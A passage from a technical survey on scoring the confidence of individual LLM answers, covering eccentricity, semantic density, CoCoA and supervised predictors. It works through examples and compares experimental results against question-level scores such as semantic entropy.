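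### Eccentricity

Lin and colleagues' other answer-specific score gives each sample a position in space and measures its distance from the centre. The similarities alone do not supply positions, so they compute a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

Here W is the table of similarities wᵢⱼ, D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L contains one number for each sample. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each sample k coordinates, vⱼ, and answers that agree with one another receive similar coordinates. With v̄ as the average position, the scores are:

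C_Ecc(x, sⱼ) = −‖vⱼ − v̄‖

U_Ecc(x) = √( Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖² )

In the all-or-nothing case, if k equals the number of clusters, each cluster can have its own axis, and an answer in a cluster of size n lies at 1/√n along it. Canberra is at (0.41, 0, 0), Sydney at (0, 0.58, 0) and Melbourne at (0, 0, 1). The average of the ten positions is (0.24, 0.17, 0.10), and the distances from it are 0.26, 0.48 and 0.95. The confidences are the negatives of these distances.

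In general, the squared distance is 1/n − 1/m. It falls as the cluster grows, so for a fixed number of samples, eccentricity ranks answers exactly as answer share does. The corresponding uncertainty, U_Ecc, is less informative because it depends only on the number of clusters. A cluster's n members contribute n(1/n − 1/m) = 1 − n/m, and summing over all k clusters gives k − 1. U_Ecc is therefore √(k − 1), or 1.41 for the Australian question, and it would be the same if the samples split four, three and three.

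With graded similarities, the two confidence scores can differ because eccentricity also depends on how the other answers group together. The user must choose how many coordinates to keep, and a poor choice can merge distinct groups or add noise. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on 1,000 questions kept out of the test. They note that neither score is a probability that the answer is right, although a further step fitted to marked answers can convert either score into one.

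*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses a text-embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, which serves as its position. It describes every answer as a mixture of a few extreme points. Its score, Geometric Suspicion, combines three signs of error: few nearby answers, a large distance from the main group, and reliance on an extreme point that other answers rarely use. All three also apply to an answer that is correct but unusual.

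### The probability of the answer's text

The scores so far use only what the model wrote. If the token probabilities are available, a system can also use the probability of the answer's text, known as its sequence likelihood. G-NLL does this for the greedy answer. The same calculation works for any other answer, including one written by a person, because the model can assign a probability to each token of a finished text given the tokens before it.

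In the example, the likelihood is 0.3 for "Canberra" but 0.1 for both "Melbourne" and "The capital is Canberra", so the score cannot distinguish a common answer in a rare wording from a rare answer. Long answers also have low likelihoods, because any particular long wording is rare. A common correction takes the L-th root of the probability of an L-token answer, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This raises "The capital is Canberra" to 0.56 and leaves "Canberra" at 0.3, so the correction can favour long answers over short ones.

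Cole and colleagues give three further reasons why the likelihood may differ from the chance of actually seeing an answer.

- Temperature, nucleus sampling and limits on length change which texts a system produces, but the likelihood usually comes from the unaltered model.
- The token probabilities may reserve some chance for texts that never end, so the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1.
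- A system often extracts a short answer from a longer text. The chance of that answer is the sum over every text that contains it, which is too many to compute.

Sampling avoids all three, because the samples pass through the same settings and extraction as the answer itself.

### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen based semantic density on kernel density estimation, which estimates how densely data cluster around a point. In semantic density, the points are answers, and more probable answers get more weight.

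In Qiu and Miikkulainen's ideal space of meanings, every answer is a point on a sphere of radius ½. Answers with the same meaning are at the same point, unrelated answers are at right angles, and contradictory answers are at opposite ends, so the squared distances are 0, ½ and 1. They estimate these distances without constructing the space, using an entailment classifier that reads the two answers together with the question.

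1. **Find reference answers.** Diverse beam search builds several answers at once and discourages each from repeating the token choices of the others. It returns M different texts that are all fairly probable. Qiu and Miikkulainen used M = 10.
2. **Weight them.** The weight of reference answer yᵢ is its length-normalised probability, the L-th root described above.
3. **Estimate distances.** For the answer being scored, y, the expected squared distance to yᵢ is the probability of contradiction plus half the probability of neutrality.
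4. **Apply the kernel.** A kernel is a function that converts distance into closeness. This one is 1 minus the expected squared distance, so it is 1 for the same meaning, ½ for an unrelated answer and 0 for a contradiction.
5. **Average.** The semantic density is the weighted average of the kernel values:

SD(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(y, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Diverse beam search would look for ten different texts, but the six in the example are enough to show the calculation. Their weights, in the order of the table at the start of the section, are 0.300, 0.585, 0.562, 0.200, 0.316 and 0.100. The weights add up to 1.447 for the three Canberra texts, 0.516 for the two Sydney texts and 0.100 for the Melbourne text, for a total of 2.063.

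With the classifier probabilities above, the expected squared distance is 0.02 + 0.04/2 = 0.04 for the same city and 0.88 + 0.10/2 = 0.93 for different cities. The kernel values are 0.96 and 0.07. The two candidates then have these densities:

- Canberra: (1.447 × 0.96 + 0.616 × 0.07) / 2.063 = 0.69
- Melbourne: (0.100 × 0.96 + 1.963 × 0.07) / 2.063 = 0.11

The kernel is exactly halfway between Lin and colleagues' entailment similarity and their absence-of-contradiction similarity. The three classifier probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting contradiction and half of neutrality from 1 leaves entailment plus half of neutrality. Semantic density differs from degree mainly because it weights different texts by probability, whereas degree counts how often each meaning appears.

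When texts are weighted by probability, each needs to appear only once, so a small sample covers more of the possible answers. The weighting also makes the score sensitive to wording. If the rare answer were "The capital is Melbourne", with the same text probability of 0.1, its weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.56 and its density from 0.11 to 0.27, even though the model would be no more likely to name Melbourne.

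The score also handles irrelevant answers poorly. A reply that is neutral towards every reference answer has a density of 0.5, far above Melbourne's 0.11. A fixed threshold could therefore accept an off-topic reply and reject a relevant answer that most samples contradict. For replies of several paragraphs, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest splitting the text into claims and scoring each one.

They also give a version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It replaces the weights with the number of times each text appeared among ordinary samples, and it needs more samples to be accurate. For the Australian question, it gives 0.60 for Canberra and 0.16 for Melbourne.

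### Combining probability and agreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, introduced CoCoA ("confidence and consistency-based approaches"), a score that multiplies an answer's improbability by its disagreement with other samples. Minimum Bayes risk is a rule that chooses the answer y with the lowest average loss r(y, y′) when compared with other answers y′ drawn from the same model. That average loss can also serve as a measure of the answer's uncertainty.

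Different losses lead to different scores. If the loss is 1 whenever two texts differ, the average is 1 − p(y|x), which depends only on the likelihood. If the loss is 1 − s(y, y′), where s is a similarity between 0 and 1, the average is the answer's mean dissimilarity to the samples, or 1 minus its degree confidence. CoCoA multiplies the second loss by u(y|x), a measure of how improbable the text is, such as −ln p(y|x) or 1 − p(y|x). Since u doesn't depend on y′, it comes outside the average:

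U_CoCoA(y | x) = u(y | x) × average of [1 − s(y, yᵢ)] over the samples

The following values use −ln p and all-or-nothing similarity. A higher value means less trust.

| Answer | −ln p | Mean dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| The capital is Canberra | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.9 | 2.07 |

Likelihood alone gives the last two answers the same score, but CoCoA gives them different scores. Wording still affects CoCoA, since the longer Canberra answer has almost twice the uncertainty of the shorter one.

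Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two parts, which did not work as well. The sums in the example suggest why. They are 1.60, 2.70 and 3.20, so rewording "Canberra" as "The capital is Canberra" changes the score more than switching the city in that sentence to Melbourne. Vashurin and colleagues note that BSDetector, an earlier method that adds a model's stated confidence to its consistency, needs a coefficient to balance the two.

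Another variant, which replaced the answer's own dissimilarity with the average over all pairs of samples, was also weaker. That average is the same for every answer to a question. In the example it is 0.54, and using it would make "The capital is Canberra" and "Melbourne" tie again at 1.24.

Multiplication works poorly when the model repeats an error. If all the samples agree with the answer, the mean dissimilarity is close to 0, though seldom exactly 0 because similarity models seldom return exactly 1. CoCoA's product is then small too, however improbable the text is. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* avoids this by recording two signals separately, the semantic entropy of the question and the average negative log-probability per token of a representative answer from the largest cluster.

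The similarity function must suit the task. Vashurin and colleagues used a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, though an entailment classifier worked better on TriviaQA and CoQA. They warn that a general-purpose similarity function can miss a small but decisive error in a chain of reasoning, and that varied outputs are normal in creative writing.

They developed CoCoA Light to avoid sampling when the system is in use. They sampled answers to a set of training questions and computed each greedy answer's mean dissimilarity to the samples. They then trained a small neural network to predict this mean from the language model's internal state for the answer. Training the network requires no marked answers. For a new question, the system generates the greedy answer, predicts its mean dissimilarity from the internal state and multiplies the prediction by u. The network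 was trained only on greedy answers, so there is less reason to trust its predictions for an unusual sample such as "Melbourne".

CoCoA values are not probabilities either. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) converts them into confidences between 0 and 1 by clipping and rescaling them across the whole dataset. An answer's confidence then depends partly on which other questions are in the test.

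### Predictors trained on marked answers

A supervised predictor learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, illustrate the aim with a model that may answer a question with "It's Paris", "Paris" or "London". The predictor reads the question together with the answer, so the pair containing "London" can receive a lower score than the pairs containing "Paris". Formally, they want a function g with:

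g(x, y) ≈ E[ s(y, y_true) | x, y ]

Here s is the mark that answer y would receive against the true answer, y_true, and E is the expected value. When g is used, it takes x and y as inputs but not y_true. If the marks are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, g estimates the probability that y is right. The function g was built in three steps.

1. **Generate and mark.** The language model answers a set of questions with known answers. For question answering, a reply counts as right if its word overlap with the reference is at least 0.3.
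2. **Extract features.** A language model reads each question and answer as one text. The features are its internal activations at chosen layers, together with token probabilities and the entropy of its prediction at each token.
3. **Train.** A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict the mark from the features.

The model that reads the text does not have to be the one that wrote it, so Liu and colleagues describe three versions. The white-box version uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer, and the grey-box version uses only that model's probabilities and entropies. The black-box version passes the question and answer to a separate open model and uses that model's activations, so it needs only text from the original system. Using a separate model can even give better results. On TriviaQA, reading LLaMA2-7B's answers with Gemma-7B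 gave an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 with LLaMA2-7B itself.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for using activations as well as probabilities. If a classifier is trained perfectly to predict a yes-or-no label, its output probability captures all the information its input contains about that label, so its activations would add nothing. Language models are trained to predict the next token, not whether an answer is right, so their activations may contain information about correctness that the token probabilities do not.

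Unlike the sampling methods, a supervised predictor is trained on answers marked against reference answers, so it can learn to assign low confidence to an error that every sample repeats. It needs suitable training data to do this well. For LLaMA3-8B's answers to CoQA questions, the white-box version had an AUROC of 0.769 when trained on CoQA, but 0.725 when trained on TriviaQA. The best grey-box method without training reached 0.716, so training on a different dataset removed most of the advantage.

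A predictor that reads the answer can still behave like a question-level score. If the training data contain only one answer per question, it can do well by learning which questions are hard, much as P(IK) does. It would then give "Canberra" and "Melbourne" similar scores. Training on both correct and incorrect answers to the same question removes that shortcut, because the question alone no longer determines whether the answer is correct.

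### Making a question-level method depend on the answer

The direct way to adapt semantic entropy to a single answer is to use the surprise of that answer's cluster instead of the average over all clusters. This gives the same ranking of answers as the cluster's probability, so the remaining choice is how to calculate that probability.

Lamb and colleagues define seven ways to divide the model's confidence among clusters. Four of them give the following results for the ten Australian samples. The calculations use length-normalised probabilities, and each row is rescaled to add up to 1.

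| Confidence in a cluster is proportional to | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the answers' probabilities | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the answers' probabilities | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Number of answers × product of their probabilities | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

The sum strengthens the leading cluster because it counts probability twice. Probable texts appear more often among the samples, and each appearance also has a larger weight. The last row is Lamb and colleagues' Bayesian version, which treats the count as a prior belief and the product as evidence. The product of six numbers below 1 is much smaller than a single such number, so here the rarest answer ranks first. The effect is weaker when the length-normalised probabilities are close to 1, as they can be for answers made mostly of predictable words.

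Another option is to add the answer to the samples before clustering and then recompute the entropy. Adding another "Canberra" gives clusters of seven, three and one, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Adding "Melbourne" gives six, three and two, and it rises to 0.99. Adding "Perth", which the model never sampled, creates a fourth cluster and raises it to 1.12. The new value therefore depends on the answer, but not by much. For an answer whose cluster has share p, the change is approximately:

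(−ln p − H) / (m + 1)

The numerator is the answer's surprise minus the entropy of the question, and dividing by m + 1 makes the difference small. With a hundred samples, adding one answer would barely change the score, which would still mostly rank questions. Using only the change in entropy doesn't solve this, because the change is 0 for an answer that all the samples share and also close to 0 for either answer in an even split, which deserves much less trust. The answer's surprise is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

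*SelfCheck-Eval*, a system for detecting hallucinations, adds the answer to the samples for a different reason. One of its modules estimates how common each word is across the samples and rates answers with rare words as less reliable. Adding the answer raises the count of each of its words, and the module also adds 1 to every count so that no word has a probability of 0. The ten Australian samples contain 18 words, 8 of them distinct. Without the module's adjustment for words with similar meanings, "Canberra" would have a probability of (7 + 1)/(19 + 8) = 0.30 after its addition, and "Melbourne" would have (2 + 1)/(19 + 8) = 0.11. Counting words takes little compute, but it ignores how the words fit together, so the module would treat "It is Canberra" and "It is not Canberra" much alike.

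The crudest adaptation checks whether the answer belongs to the largest cluster. A system could rank answers in the largest cluster above all others and use entropy to order the answers within each group. This would give a low rank to a greedy answer of Sydney when most samples mean Canberra. However, it treats Sydney and Melbourne alike despite their different shares of the samples, and it is unstable when two clusters are almost the same size.

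Every method that relies on clusters also depends on the classifier that forms them. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that missed matches split one meaning into several clusters, especially with the short answers in TriviaQA. If the classifier failed to match "It is Canberra" with the other wordings, the share of "Canberra" would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses GPT-4o to match answers, on the grounds that embedding similarity cannot reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a nearly identical but different answer. This adds calls to another large model.

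### Access and cost

The methods differ in what they require from the language model and in how much extra work each answer takes. The table assumes ten samples or reference answers and entailment checks in both directions.

| Score | Canberra | Melbourne | Access to the model | Extra work for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, by meaning | 0.60 | 0.10 | Text | 10 samples, up to 20 entailment checks |
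| Degree, by entailment | 0.57 | 0.11 | Text | 10 samples, up to 20 entailment checks |
| Eccentricity | −0.26 | −0.95 | Text | 10 samples, 90 entailment checks |
| Likelihood of the text | 0.30 | 0.10 | Token probabilities | None if recorded during generation |
| Semantic density | 0.69 | 0.11 | Text and token probabilities | 10 reference answers, up to 20 entailment checks |
| CoCoA (higher means less trust) | 0.48 | 2.07 | Text and token probabilities | 10 samples, 10 similarity comparisons |
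| Supervised predictor | Depends on training | Depends on training | Text, or internal activations | One reading of the question and answer |

Generating the samples usually takes the most computation, since the entailment classifier is much smaller than the language model. Each question needs only one set of samples, which can be used to score every answer to it. A system that already computes semantic entropy can therefore compute answer share for all ten samples with no further model calls. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* nevertheless suggests that CoCoA may require too much computation where users need an immediate reply. CoCoA Light and supervised predictors shift most of the computation to training, but a supervised predictor also needs a set of marked answers, and possibly a new set when the type of question changes.

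## What experiments show when every answer is scored

If the scored answers are random samples, an answer-specific score should do better than a question-level one. Its advantage should be largest when a model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2023 on LLaMA, LLaMA-2, OPT and GPT-3.5. Each model gave 20 answers to each of about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 8,000 from CoQA and 3,600 from NQ. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' own in 91% to 98% of the cases they checked, depending on the dataset.

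### The same twenty answers, scored two ways

Lin and colleagues tested whether a question-level score predicts expected accuracy, the fraction of the 20 answers to a question that are right. They also tested whether an answer-specific score predicts individual accuracy, whether a particular answer is right. For this second test, they divided the answers into 20 sets, each with one answer to every question, calculated the result for each set, and averaged the results.

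Degree has a question-level version and an answer-specific version, which allows a close comparison. The table gives their AUARC in percent, in that order, using entailment as the similarity.

| Dataset | LLaMA | OPT | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85.3 → 88.9 | 52.1 → 56.1 | 93.1 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 94.9 |
| CoQA | 81.5 → 84.6 | 73.9 → 77.8 | 90.2 → 89.8 | 88.6 → 88.0 |
| NQ | 41.1 → 46.5 | 18.4 → 21.3 | 63.4 → 63.6 | 74.4 → 74.7 |

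The answer-specific version gained 2.9 to 5.5 points with LLaMA and OPT, but almost nothing with LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, where it sometimes did slightly worse. For eccentricity, the gain was 2.2 to 5.4 points with LLaMA and OPT, and between −0.3 and 0.5 with the other two models.

Scores that exist only at the question level had the same AUARC in both settings. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, semantic entropy stayed at 79.2 and the continuous version of the cluster count at 85.0. The two values must be equal for each score because a question-level score rejects questions in the same order whichever of the 20 answers the tester marks, so the average of the 20 accuracy curves is the curve for expected accuracy. The left-hand numbers in the table therefore also measure how well question-level degree predicts individual answers, which makes the rise from 85.3 to 88.9 a fair comparison even though the two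 settings have different targets.

AUARC values with different targets are not comparable in general, and comparing each one with its own ceiling can mislead. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, question-level degree was 1.8 points below its ceiling of 87.0, and answer-specific degree was 2.4 points below its ceiling of 91.2. The question-level version was closer to its ceiling even though it was worse at choosing which answers to reject.

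The equality also fails if the two settings use different answers. When Lin and colleagues computed scores from only three samples, the number of clusters had an AUARC of 76.5 for expected accuracy and 81.0 for individual accuracy, again for LLaMA on TriviaQA. This is probably because expected accuracy still used all 20 answers, while individual accuracy used only the three that went into the score. A score computed from a few samples predicts the accuracy of those samples better than the accuracy of other answers.

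AUROC requires right-or-wrong labels, so expected accuracy cannot be its target. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested the question-level scores on individual answers. The next table gives AUROC for degree, again with the question-level version first.

| Dataset | LLaMA | OPT | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.871 → 0.946 | 0.872 → 0.928 | 0.891 → 0.894 | 0.807 → 0.805 |
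| CoQA | 0.782 → 0.849 | 0.765 → 0.841 | 0.778 → 0.768 | 0.715 → 0.694 |
| NQ | 0.759 → 0.840 | 0.779 → 0.835 | 0.763 → 0.766 | 0.674 → 0.678 |

The largest loss, 0.022, was for GPT-3.5 on CoQA. A plausible explanation is noise in the entailment classifier. If nearly all the samples mean the same thing, differences between their degrees come mostly from wording, and averaging over the 20 answers removes much of that noise. GPT-3.5 also graded its own answers here, so its results are weaker evidence than the other models'.

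These comparisons better isolate the effect of scoring individual answers than a comparison with semantic entropy does. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.766, against 0.946 for answer-specific degree. But question-level degree already reached 0.871, so more than half of the difference did not come from scoring individual answers.

### The advantage grows with the number of samples

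Lin and colleagues repeated the tests with fewer samples. The table compares the AUROC of the two versions of degree on individual answers from LLaMA.

| Samples | TriviaQA, question-level | TriviaQA, answer-specific | NQ, question-level | NQ, answer-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.752 | 0.784 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.939 | 0.754 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.871 | 0.946 | 0.759 | 0.840 |

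With three samples, the answer-specific version did only slightly better than the question-level version. If all three answers differ in meaning, each has a share of one third, so common and rare answers get the same score. More samples can separate them, but the question-level version improved little after the first five. A study that draws only a few samples may therefore find little difference between the two kinds of score, even for a model whose answers vary widely.

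### How much room there is to gain

The ceilings help to explain why only LLaMA and OPT benefited. Lin and colleagues calculated each ceiling by using the true accuracy itself as the score. For individual answers, the result depends only on the model's overall accuracy, a. An ideal score rejects every wrong answer before any right one. If the system keeps a fraction k of the answers, their accuracy is 1 when k is at most a, and a/k when k is larger. The area under this curve is:

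a + a ln(1/a) = a(1 − ln a)

LLaMA got 23.6% of its NQ answers right, which gives a ceiling of 57.7%, the value Lin and colleagues report.

The ceiling for question-level scores is equally high only if each question's answers are either all right or all wrong. If every question had the same fraction of right answers, a question-level score could do no better than random rejection, and its ceiling would be a. The gap between the ceilings can therefore range from 0 to −a ln a. The last column below divides the actual gap by this maximum.

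| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | Question-level ceiling | Answer-specific ceiling | Gap | Share of largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, NQ | 23.6 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 10.0 | 29% |
| LLaMA, CoQA | 62.5 | 86.3 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 19% |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 61.2 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 4.2 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, NQ | 62.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 1.3 | 5% |
| LLaMA-2, TriviaQA | 76.2 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 0.4 | 2% |
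| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 87.4 | 99.09 | 99.17 | 0.08 | 1% |

Higher accuracy is not the main reason for the small gaps. Three rows have an accuracy of about 62%, but their gaps are 5.6, 4.2 and 1.3 points. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap of the three because its answers to a question were more often all right or all wrong.

Sampling settings account for much of the difference between LLaMA and LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 ran at its default temperature of 0.6, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, while the other models ran at temperature 1 without nucleus sampling. When Lin and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, LLaMA's gap on TriviaQA fell from 4.2 points to 0.5, the same as LLaMA-2's at that temperature. On NQ it fell from 10.0 to 3.6. GPT-3.5 had a gap of only 0.08 on TriviaQA even at temperature 1.

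If newer models answer more consistently, the choice between the two kinds of score should matter less on questions like these, and better information about which questions a model gets wrong would matter more. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA, the best question-level score had an AUARC of 88.8, which is 8.7 points below the question-level ceiling. Scoring individual answers would raise that ceiling by only 0.35 points. More samples may not provide the missing information about wrong answers, since they do not reveal errors that the model repeats.

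Consistency also depends on the questions, so a better model won't necessarily have a small gap on every dataset. GPT-3.5's gap was about 16 times as large on NQ as on TriviaQA. Harder questions or a higher temperature could make a newer model give mixed answers too.

### Semantic density on seven models

In a larger comparison published in 2024, Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven open models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Mixtral families, each with at least 7 billion parameters, on CoQA, TriviaQA, NQ and SciQ, a set of science questions. They generated ten answers to each question with diverse beam search. They scored each distinct text among the ten, and used all ten as references for the methods that needed them.

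Semantic density had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. These are the averages over the seven models for five of the seven methods:

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.768 | 0.702 |
| Degree | 0.739 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.702 | 0.770 | 0.693 | 0.617 |
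| Semantic entropy | 0.618 | 0.676 | 0.612 | 0.580 |
| P(True) | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.555 |

On TriviaQA, semantic density ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 and semantic entropy from 0.66 to 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues had obtained 0.83 for semantic entropy on the same dataset when they scored one answer per question. It would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to the change in scored answers, because the two studies differ in other ways:

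- **Models.** Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, which is older and less accurate than the models in the 2024 comparison.
- **Samples.** Semantic entropy normally uses random samples, but here it used answers from diverse beam search. In Kuhn and colleagues' own experiment, switching to ordinary beam search lowered its AUROC by 0.023.
- **Duplicates.** A text that the model would give nine times in ten counts once, the same as a text that it would almost never give.
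- **Marking.** Both studies marked an answer as right if its word overlap with a reference was above 0.3, but Qiu and Miikkulainen applied this rule to many unusual texts. When they raised the threshold, AUROC generally rose for semantic density and fell for most other methods.

Removing duplicates particularly disadvantages question-level scores. Suppose a model almost always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Its entropy is close to 0, which is a good guide to the answers users will see. But diverse beam search is designed to produce different texts, so it may add "Lyon" to the answers being scored. The low entropy then counts as an error for "Lyon", even though the model would hardly ever give that answer. Random sampling would include "Lyon" only as often as users would see it.

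The settings may also have given semantic density an advantage. Qiu and Miikkulainen rescaled the token probabilities in its weights to a temperature of 0.1, but they describe no such rescaling for the other methods. For the one-word Australian answers, with original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this would give Canberra nearly all the weight. Semantic density would then measure little more than whether an answer agrees with the model's most probable answer.

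The degree baseline appears to give each answer its own score. Qiu and Miikkulainen do not say so explicitly, but they describe the baseline as the diagonal of the degree matrix, which has one value for each answer. If it does score each answer separately, the table shows how much semantic density improves on a simpler score of the same kind. On TriviaQA, semantic density was 0.169 above semantic entropy, but degree was already 0.118 above it. On NQ, degree and semantic density were almost equal.

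Degree also did better than semantic density in the two cases where semantic density did not score highest. The gap was larger for Llama-3-8B on CoQA, where degree had an AUROC of 0.795 and semantic density had 0.738. Qiu and Miikkulainen traced both results to badly calibrated text probabilities, which degree does not use.

They also calculated AUROC separately for each beam group, or position in the sequence of answers that diverse beam search produces. The first group contains the greedy answer to each question, and later groups contain more varied answers. Semantic density performed well in every group, while the other methods either did worse throughout or varied from group to group. Since each group has only one answer per question, semantic density's lead within a group cannot come from ranking several answers to the same question. Its good results in the first group suggest that it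 is also good at predicting which greedy answers are wrong.

### Where answer-specific scores lose

The results for P(True) show that scoring the individual answer is not enough. P(True) performed worse than semantic entropy on average on all four datasets in the 2024 comparison. Lin and colleagues found the same in 2023 for every model and dataset on which they tested both. For OPT on TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.418, worse than chance, while semantic entropy had 0.862. P(True) works only if a model can judge its own answers, and these models did so poorly.

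Semantic entropy sometimes outperformed even a strong answer-specific score. For LLaMA-2 on TriviaQA with 20 samples, Lin and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.898 for semantic entropy and 0.894 for answer-specific degree. With three samples, the gap was much larger, with 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.821 for degree. Qiu and Miikkulainen had seven models each summarise 500 documents, using one sentence per document. Semantic density did best for six of the models, but for Llama-2-70B it scored 0.552, below semantic entropy's 0.579.

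The 2025 rankings by Ielanskyi and colleagues also do not show a general advantage for answer-specific scores. The team counted how often each method was among the three best on question-answering benchmarks, using several language models to mark the answers. A length-normalised version of semantic entropy made the top three on 56% of the benchmarks, compared with 38% for G-NLL and 25% for P(True). Their formula pairs each question with a single generated answer, and they mention generating answers with beam search. If they marked only those answers, distinguishing between several answers to one question could not improve a method's result.

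Methods of the same kind also differed more than the two kinds did. The version of semantic entropy without length normalisation made the top three on only 13% of the benchmarks. The gap between the two versions is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that length normalisation does harm in nearly every setting except detecting altered inputs. The two versions may have been swapped somewhere. Whether or not they were, a version of semantic entropy made the top three more often than any other method listed.

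The 18-point lead over G-NLL also depends on how the tester marks answers. When each method was scored under the marking rule that favoured it, length-normalised semantic entropy reached 67% and G-NLL scored slightly higher.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also combined their results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two methods, and the method with the better result wins. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one of winning. P(True) did not stand out on any type of task, which agrees with the older results. For longer outputs in code generation, both G-NLL and EigenScore, a method based on the spread of several samples, did well. The researchers concluded that no method is best for every task.

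Other recent work supports scoring the individual answer. For example, Vashurin and colleagues found in 2025 that CoCoA works less well with a question-level measure of disagreement. The newer evidence thus favours using answer-specific information in some methods, but it does not favour every answer-specific method over every question-level one.

Cole and colleagues' comparison of repetition and diversity has a similar limitation. They counted repetitions of only the greedy answer, so both scores had one value per question. The comparison can show whether the greedy answer's share is a better guide than the number of distinct answers, but not whether repetition can separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

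### Ranking the answers to one question

A high AUROC over many questions says very little about how well a score ranks different answers to the same question. Each of Lin and colleagues' calculations used one answer per question, so it never compared two answers to the same one. Pooling all the answers barely changes this when a dataset is large. Suppose there are N questions with m answers each, and question i has rᵢ right answers. The number of pairs with a right and a wrong answer is:

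- Σ rᵢ(m − rᵢ) for pairs from the same question;
- (Σ rᵢ) × (Σ (m − rᵢ)) for all pairs.

The share of pairs that compare answers to the same question is highest when every question has the same number of right answers, and it then equals 1/N, where N is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, that is at most one pair in 1,000, so replacing a random order within each question with a perfect one would raise the pooled AUROC by no more than 0.0005.

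In the earlier example with two questions, 37 of the 99 pairs consisted of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Without them, entropy would order 56 of the remaining 62 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90, while answer share would still have 1.0. In a large dataset, nearly all the benefit of an answer-specific score comes from comparing answers to different questions. For example, it can rank "Lyon", a wrong answer to an easy question, below a right answer to a harder one.

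Testing how well a score ranks the answers to the same question requires a separate measure. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, the tester calculates AUROC over that question's answers alone, then averages the results across questions. A question-level score always gets exactly 0.5, because it gives every answer to a question the same value. An answer-specific score gets 1 on a question if it ranks all the right answers above all the wrong ones.

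If only one meaning is right, the AUROC of answer share on a question is the fraction of wrong answers that belong to smaller clusters than the right one, with those in clusters of equal size counting as half. In the Suez Canal example, the clusters had four, three, two and one answers. If the cluster of three had the right year, 1869, three of the seven wrong answers would be in smaller clusters. The AUROC for this question would then be 3/7, or 0.43, which is worse than chance because the most common answer is wrong.

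The average leaves out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. For a consistent model, that could be most of the dataset, so a study should report how many questions remain. It should also report whether questions count equally or in proportion to their number of pairs, since questions with an even split of right and wrong answers have the most pairs.

A score can rank the answers to each question well without being a useful measure of confidence, as the negative z-score example showed. A system that must decide whether to reply at all needs scores it can compare across questions.

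A more practical test is to select the highest-scoring answer to each question and measure how often it is right. A question-level score cannot help with this choice, because it is the same for every answer to a question. Lin and colleagues ran this test without rejecting any questions, and found that selecting answers by most of their confidence scores improved accuracy significantly.

A fair test of selecting an answer from several samples should include the greedy answer for comparison, which takes a single run to produce. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the average accuracy of a sampled answer from 61% to 74% without any selection. An answer chosen from 20 samples at temperature 1 could therefore be much more accurate than a random one and still be no more accurate than the greedy answer.

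## When the question is the right thing to score

A score that gives every answer to a question the same value cannot help a system choose between answers, but it can help with decisions made before there is an answer, such as whether to decline the question, look up documents, ask what the user meant, or pass the question to a stronger model. C(x, y) is undefined until the system has written an answer y. Even if the system has a draft, new documents or another model will usually lead to a different answer, so the decision is still about the question.

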